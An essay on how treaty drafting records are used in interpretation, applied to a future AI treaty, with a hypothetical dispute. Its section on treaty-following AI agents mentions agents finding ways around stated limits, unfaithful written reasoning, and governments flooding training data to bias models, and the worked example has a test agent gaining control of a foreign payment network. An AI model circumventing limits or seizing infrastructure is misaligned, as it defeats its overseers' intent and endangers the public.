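The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller writes in Opinio Juris' *New Essay on SSRN* (2011) that the conference never discussed the legal status of the understandings. Lawyers began arguing about it within days. Marko Milanovic thought the understandings were part of the treaty's context or a later agreement between the parties, and so in practice as binding as the Statute. Heller replied in Opinio Juris' *Are the Aggression "Understandings" Valid?* (2010) that this would make the Statute's amendment procedure irrelevant, because the parties could change any rule by calling the change an understanding. In Opinio Juris' *Why the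 VCLT Does Not Save Understanding Seven* (2010), he added that the wording of Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (VCLT) does not cover them.

Timing is one difficulty. States concluded the Rome Statute in 1998, so a text from 2010 was hardly made in connection with its conclusion. Milanovic's side can answer that the relevant treaty is the 2010 amendment, which the same delegates adopted at the same meeting. Heller (2012), in *The Uncertain Legal Status of the Aggression Understandings*, considered four possible answers, each with a different consequence for the judges:

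- If the understandings are amendments, they need to go through the Statute's amendment procedure.
- If they fall under Article 31, judges must take them into account.
- If they are an agreement among some of the parties to modify the treaty, they affect only those parties.
- If they fall under Article 32, judges may consult them but don't have to.

Milanovic has the better case where an understanding explains an unclear word, since explaining "manifest" does not amend it. Heller's objection gets stronger as an understanding comes closer to creating a new rule, and "none by itself" is fairly close. The Advocate (2022), a Canadian lawyers' journal, took a middle position, calling the understandings non-binding but meant to be strongly persuasive. The International Criminal Court has never tried anyone for aggression, so its judges have not had to choose between these views. The Nuremberg Academy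 reports that 49 states have ratified the amendments.

The parties met the same problem again in New York in 2017, when they adopted by consensus a resolution on whose nationals the Court could try for aggression. A comment published by ICC Forum agrees with the resolution's reading of the Statute but argues that it does not necessarily bind the judges.

The environmental understandings of 1976 left the same uncertainty. One sentence in an AI treaty would prevent it: "The understandings adopted with this treaty form part of its context for the purpose of interpretation." If a delegation rejects that sentence, the others learn before signing that they do not have a firm agreement.

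### Public or secret, verbatim or summary

Drafting records can be easy, difficult or impossible to find, according to *À la Recherche des Travaux Préparatoires*, a research guide by Pratter, a law librarian at the University of Texas. The governments that founded the European Economic Community kept the records of its founding treaty closed for 35 years. The Council of Europe still keeps nearly all its records confidential. In 1965 its parliamentary assembly asked the governments to publish them, but they refused and offered explanatory reports instead. The exception is the record of the European Convention on Human Rights, which fills eight volumes. Readers can now search it online for free, using a chart that links each article to the passages about it (ECHR Blog, 2026). Most records are chronological, so a reader without such a chart may have to go through years of meetings to trace one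 phrase.

Secrecy helps negotiations because delegates make concessions more easily when nobody at home is watching. AI talks would also need to keep some evidence secret, such as tests showing how a model helped somebody grow a pathogen. Delegates could publish their reasons and keep the test results in a closed file, as long as every party can read it. The tribunal in the Young Loan arbitration, a dispute over Germany's pre-war debts, held that the drafting record normally includes only written material that was accessible and known to all the original parties. A file that only one government holds would not meet that standard, and most of the American papers on the missile treaty probably would not have met it either.

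The quality of the record also matters in national courts. Pratter notes that American judges use drafting history more freely than Article 32 suggests, and the Supreme Court has described it as a traditional aid to interpreting treaties. If a California company were accused of breaking a law that implements an AI treaty, the judge would probably read the minutes of the negotiations.

A summary is quick to read, but its accuracy depends on whoever wrote it. Summaries by an independent secretariat carry more weight than a record the parties have not agreed on, written by the host or one of the delegations. A verbatim transcript avoids the summary writer's choices. Software has made transcripts cheap, but automatic transcription can get the disputed word wrong. Le Bouthillier sees no reason why a state could not submit a video of the session. It is probably best to record every formal meeting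 and have the committee write a short report giving the reason for each change of wording.

### Sessions that leave no record, and several languages

In 1989 the International Court of Justice had to interpret an article on UN experts in a 1946 convention. A subcommittee had added the article after the first draft, and the official records did not show why. Milan Bartoš, a member of the International Law Commission, warned that last-minute amendments sometimes make a text almost meaningless, and that people then forget them.

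Interpreters tend to give particular attention to papers from just before adoption, when delegates are least likely to write anything down. To help fill this gap, the chair could report to the next formal meeting after each closed session, stating which wording the delegates had agreed on, and which proposals had failed and why. Delegations would have a week to correct the report, and nobody would have to disclose who conceded what.

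Differences between languages cause problems in the record as well as in the treaty. A minute-taker who listens through an interpreter may write "safety" when a Chinese or Russian delegate meant "security". Whenever a meeting discusses a definition, the secretariat should print the term in every authentic language beside the minutes and ask native speakers to confirm that the versions match.

### States that join later

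In 1929 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, decided a dispute between Poland and six other governments, including Britain, France and Germany. The Treaty of Versailles had put the River Oder under an international commission, and the governments disagreed about whether the commission's powers extended to two tributaries inside Poland. The Court refused to use the records of the conference that wrote the treaty because three of the states before it had not taken part in the drafting. It relied on the text and general principles of river law, and decided that the powers did extend into Poland.

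The International Law Commission later rejected the idea that the drafting record cannot be used against a state that was absent from the talks. It reasoned that a government thinking of joining a treaty can ask to see the record first. One member, Shabtai Rosenne, had noticed that states that join late readily quote the record when it suits them. Some scholars still follow the 1929 decision, and even its critics agree that nobody should use papers against a state that was refused access to them. In the 1995 case against Bahrain, Qatar objected to a Saudi draft, saying that nobody had sent it a copy. The judges noted the objection but did not need to rule on it, because they did not rely on the draft.

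The Commission's approach is the only workable one for an AI treaty. If twenty governments wrote the text and a hundred joined afterwards, the 1929 approach would make the record useless in most disputes. But the Commission's approach is fair only if joining governments can read the records. The treaty's secretariat should therefore give each of them the complete record, including the closed files, and time to ask questions before ratifying.

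### How a record misleads

Delegates who know that lawyers will read the minutes can tailor their statements to those lawyers. At the Vienna conference the British delegate warned that if drafting records had the same rank as the text, "there would be no end to debate". Article 32 reduces the benefit of planting a statement, but a delegate can still read out a convenient interpretation late on the final evening and hope that nobody answers. A later reader should check whether the other delegations had a real chance to reply. The chair can give them one by accepting written replies for two weeks and printing them next to the statement.

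A related mistake is to read too much into silence in the record. In 1996, in a case between Iran and the United States, the International Court of Justice rejected a reading of their friendship treaty partly because nobody had put it forward in the negotiations. Le Bouthillier advises caution about such reasoning, since records rarely cover the whole negotiation. Sometimes each side deliberately avoids a question, hoping that the text will favour its own position if a dispute arises. Silence is especially poor evidence about new technology, because delegates who never discussed a training method may not have known that it was possible.

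Selective quotation is the most common problem. Uruguay's delegate in Vienna remarked that one could find something in the preparatory work to support almost any contention. Governments change their minds during a negotiation, and a lawyer can quote the opening speech of a delegation that later voted the other way. A reader can check a quotation by finding the same delegation's last statement on the point and seeing whether the wording it was discussing survived into the final text.

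### The Shenzhen talks

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first described the agreement as covering "any military decisions" that the technology makes, then said that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. An automated air-defence system that fired forty missiles at incoming drones before any officer reacted would break the agreement under his first description but might not under his second.

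No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It attributes the remark to Xi alone and does not mention armed forces. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or what makes an operation "major".

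A spoken promise can bind a state. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister, Nils Ihlen, told a Danish envoy that Norway would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland, and in 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to it. But Ihlen had written down the statement himself, so his wording was known. In the Shenzhen case, the public evidence is one official's recollection in a television interview, which exists in two versions. That evidence belongs near the bottom of the ranking. It is useful against the United States, because a US official made the statement, but almost useless against China.

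The two governments kept a better record after Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024. Both governments' written accounts affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government can easily deny having accepted a statement that appears in both accounts, although such a statement is not a treaty. American and Chinese officials could still write matching statements for Shenzhen, and trying would soon show whether they have the same agreement in mind.

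### AI systems as readers of treaties

An AI model can search thousands of pages of meeting records in several languages within minutes, which should help small foreign ministries most. It can just as quickly find a quotation to support almost any position. A lawyer who uses one should ask for the best evidence both for and against the government's case, and check each passage in the original document.

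*Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes going much further. States would build AI agents that follow their government's instructions unless doing so would break a designated treaty. The agent would have to interpret that treaty every time it acted, using the Vienna Convention's rules. It would look up related agreements and later practice in a database, and consult the drafting record where those rules allow.

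A human adviser who reads a bare list of limits may know from experience what worried the negotiators. An AI agent given the same list could find a way around it that defeats the treaty's purpose, so the paper recommends stating the treaty's aims in full. Because agents can handle very long texts, drafters could also write separate rules for individual data centres or military bases. The paper acknowledges that longer texts bring new ambiguities, and that agents working from different language versions might interpret the treaty differently. American agents might also follow American courts and give the drafting record more weight than Chinese agents would.

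Scattered or closed records are a practical obstacle, because an AI agent cannot consult minutes that exist only on paper in an archive. False records are a more serious problem. A language model's answers about the law may depend more on how often a claim appears in its training data than on who made it. Governments could therefore publish large amounts of text supporting their preferred reading so that models trained on it repeat that reading. Propagandists already use this method on political subjects. *Treaty-Following AI* describes the Pravda network, a set of websites and accounts that produced up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day. In tests, leading chatbots repeated the network's false narratives at least 33% of the time.

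The paper's main remedy is an authenticated collection of documents. Agents would be set to rely only on these documents for the treaty text and the parties' practice, which would keep out forged minutes and mass-produced commentary. The dispute would then shift to which documents to include. If a government had planted a statement in the real minutes, that statement would also be authenticated with the rest. Each document therefore needs a label giving its rank, so that an agent does not treat a national declaration as an agreed understanding.

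Another possible protection in the paper is to count the agents' own decisions as evidence of state practice. Each agent might make hundreds of thousands of recorded decisions a year, and that record could keep the treaty's meaning stable. This seems risky because decisions by one government's agents, however many, show only that government's view.

It is also unclear whose side the agent should take. A neutral judge looks for the best reading of a treaty, but a government's lawyer often looks for a defensible reading that suits the client. The paper argues that states are unlikely to deploy agents that ignore their interests, and suggests that they might tolerate small differences in how each side's agents apply the text. For a term like "catastrophic harm" the differences could be large. The other side could not settle the matter by reading an agent's explanation, because a model's written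 reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer. The paper argues that independent human experts should keep final authority over interpretation. They would need a record they can read without the agent's help.

### A worked dispute

Suppose thirty states, including Arden, conclude a new treaty with this article:

> No party shall allow an AI system operating from its territory to gain control, without permission, of infrastructure essential to the civilian population of another party. This prohibition applies whether or not harm follows.

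They adopt one agreed understanding, and the treaty makes it part of the context:

> "Infrastructure essential to the civilian population" includes the supply of electricity, drinking water and emergency medical care. "Control" means the ability to interrupt or alter the service.

The treaty forbids reservations. Belmar joins two years later, after receiving the published record. A company in Arden then tests an agent on the open internet, with the regulator's approval. The agent enters the network of Belmar's only card-payment operator and for nine hours is able to shut it down. It doesn't, and nobody loses any money. Belmar accuses Arden of a breach, and the two governments find five relevant documents:

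- In the summary record, a delegation proposes adding "payment networks" to the understanding. The committee rejects this by 13 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. Two opponents say payments are a commercial matter, one says the word "includes" already leaves the list open, and ten give no reason.
- The committee's report states that the list "is not exhaustive".
- On signing, Arden declares that it understands the article not to cover commercial services such as payments. No government replies.
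- A note in Arden's files says that in a closed session the chair called payments "out".
- Arden's foreign ministry told its parliament that the article "could be read to cover payment networks", and that the declaration would guard against this.

They start with the ordinary meaning of "essential". Belmar points out that nine in ten purchases there are by card, including food and medicine, and that shops keep little cash. Arden answers that people can survive for some days without paying by card. Both readings are possible, though Belmar's fits the phrase "civilian population" well, because a failure would affect nearly everyone.

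The interpreter next considers the agreed understanding as context. Arden argues that everything on the list protects life within hours or days, so an unlisted service must do the same. Belmar relies on the word "includes" and adds that the ban applies before any harm occurs, which suggests that its purpose is prevention. Arden's argument is plausible enough to leave the text ambiguous, so the drafting record can help determine the meaning.

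Arden quotes the vote and says that the delegates decided against covering payments. Belmar quotes the delegate who thought the addition unnecessary. Ten of the thirteen opponents gave no reason, so the vote shows only that payment networks, unlike electricity, are not automatically covered. The committee's report is better evidence because it gives the whole committee's view, and it means that an unlisted service can still qualify. Belmar was absent and could cite the River Oder case to exclude the vote, but the same argument would exclude the report, which helps its case.

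Arden's declaration shows how Arden read the article. The other governments' silence does not make that reading a shared one, because they had no duty to answer. If the treaty had not banned reservations, Arden could have argued that its declaration was really a reservation. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that joins without objecting to an existing reservation normally counts as having accepted it, so the treaty as it applied between Arden and Belmar might not have covered payments.

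The note from the closed session should be given almost no weight against Belmar, because Belmar had no access to it. The paper for Arden's parliament weakens Arden's case, even though it is also outside the drafting record, because it shows that Arden's own lawyers thought Belmar's reading was possible.

Belmar should narrowly win. Payment networks can be essential, this one was, and the agent was able to interrupt it, which meets the agreed definition of control. Arden also "allowed" this, because its regulator approved a test with an open connection. Under the same text, Arden would probably win if the case involved a country where most people still pay in cash. The delegation that lost the vote could have prevented much of the argument by asking the committee to add a line to its report saying whether payment networks were excluded or merely unlisted.
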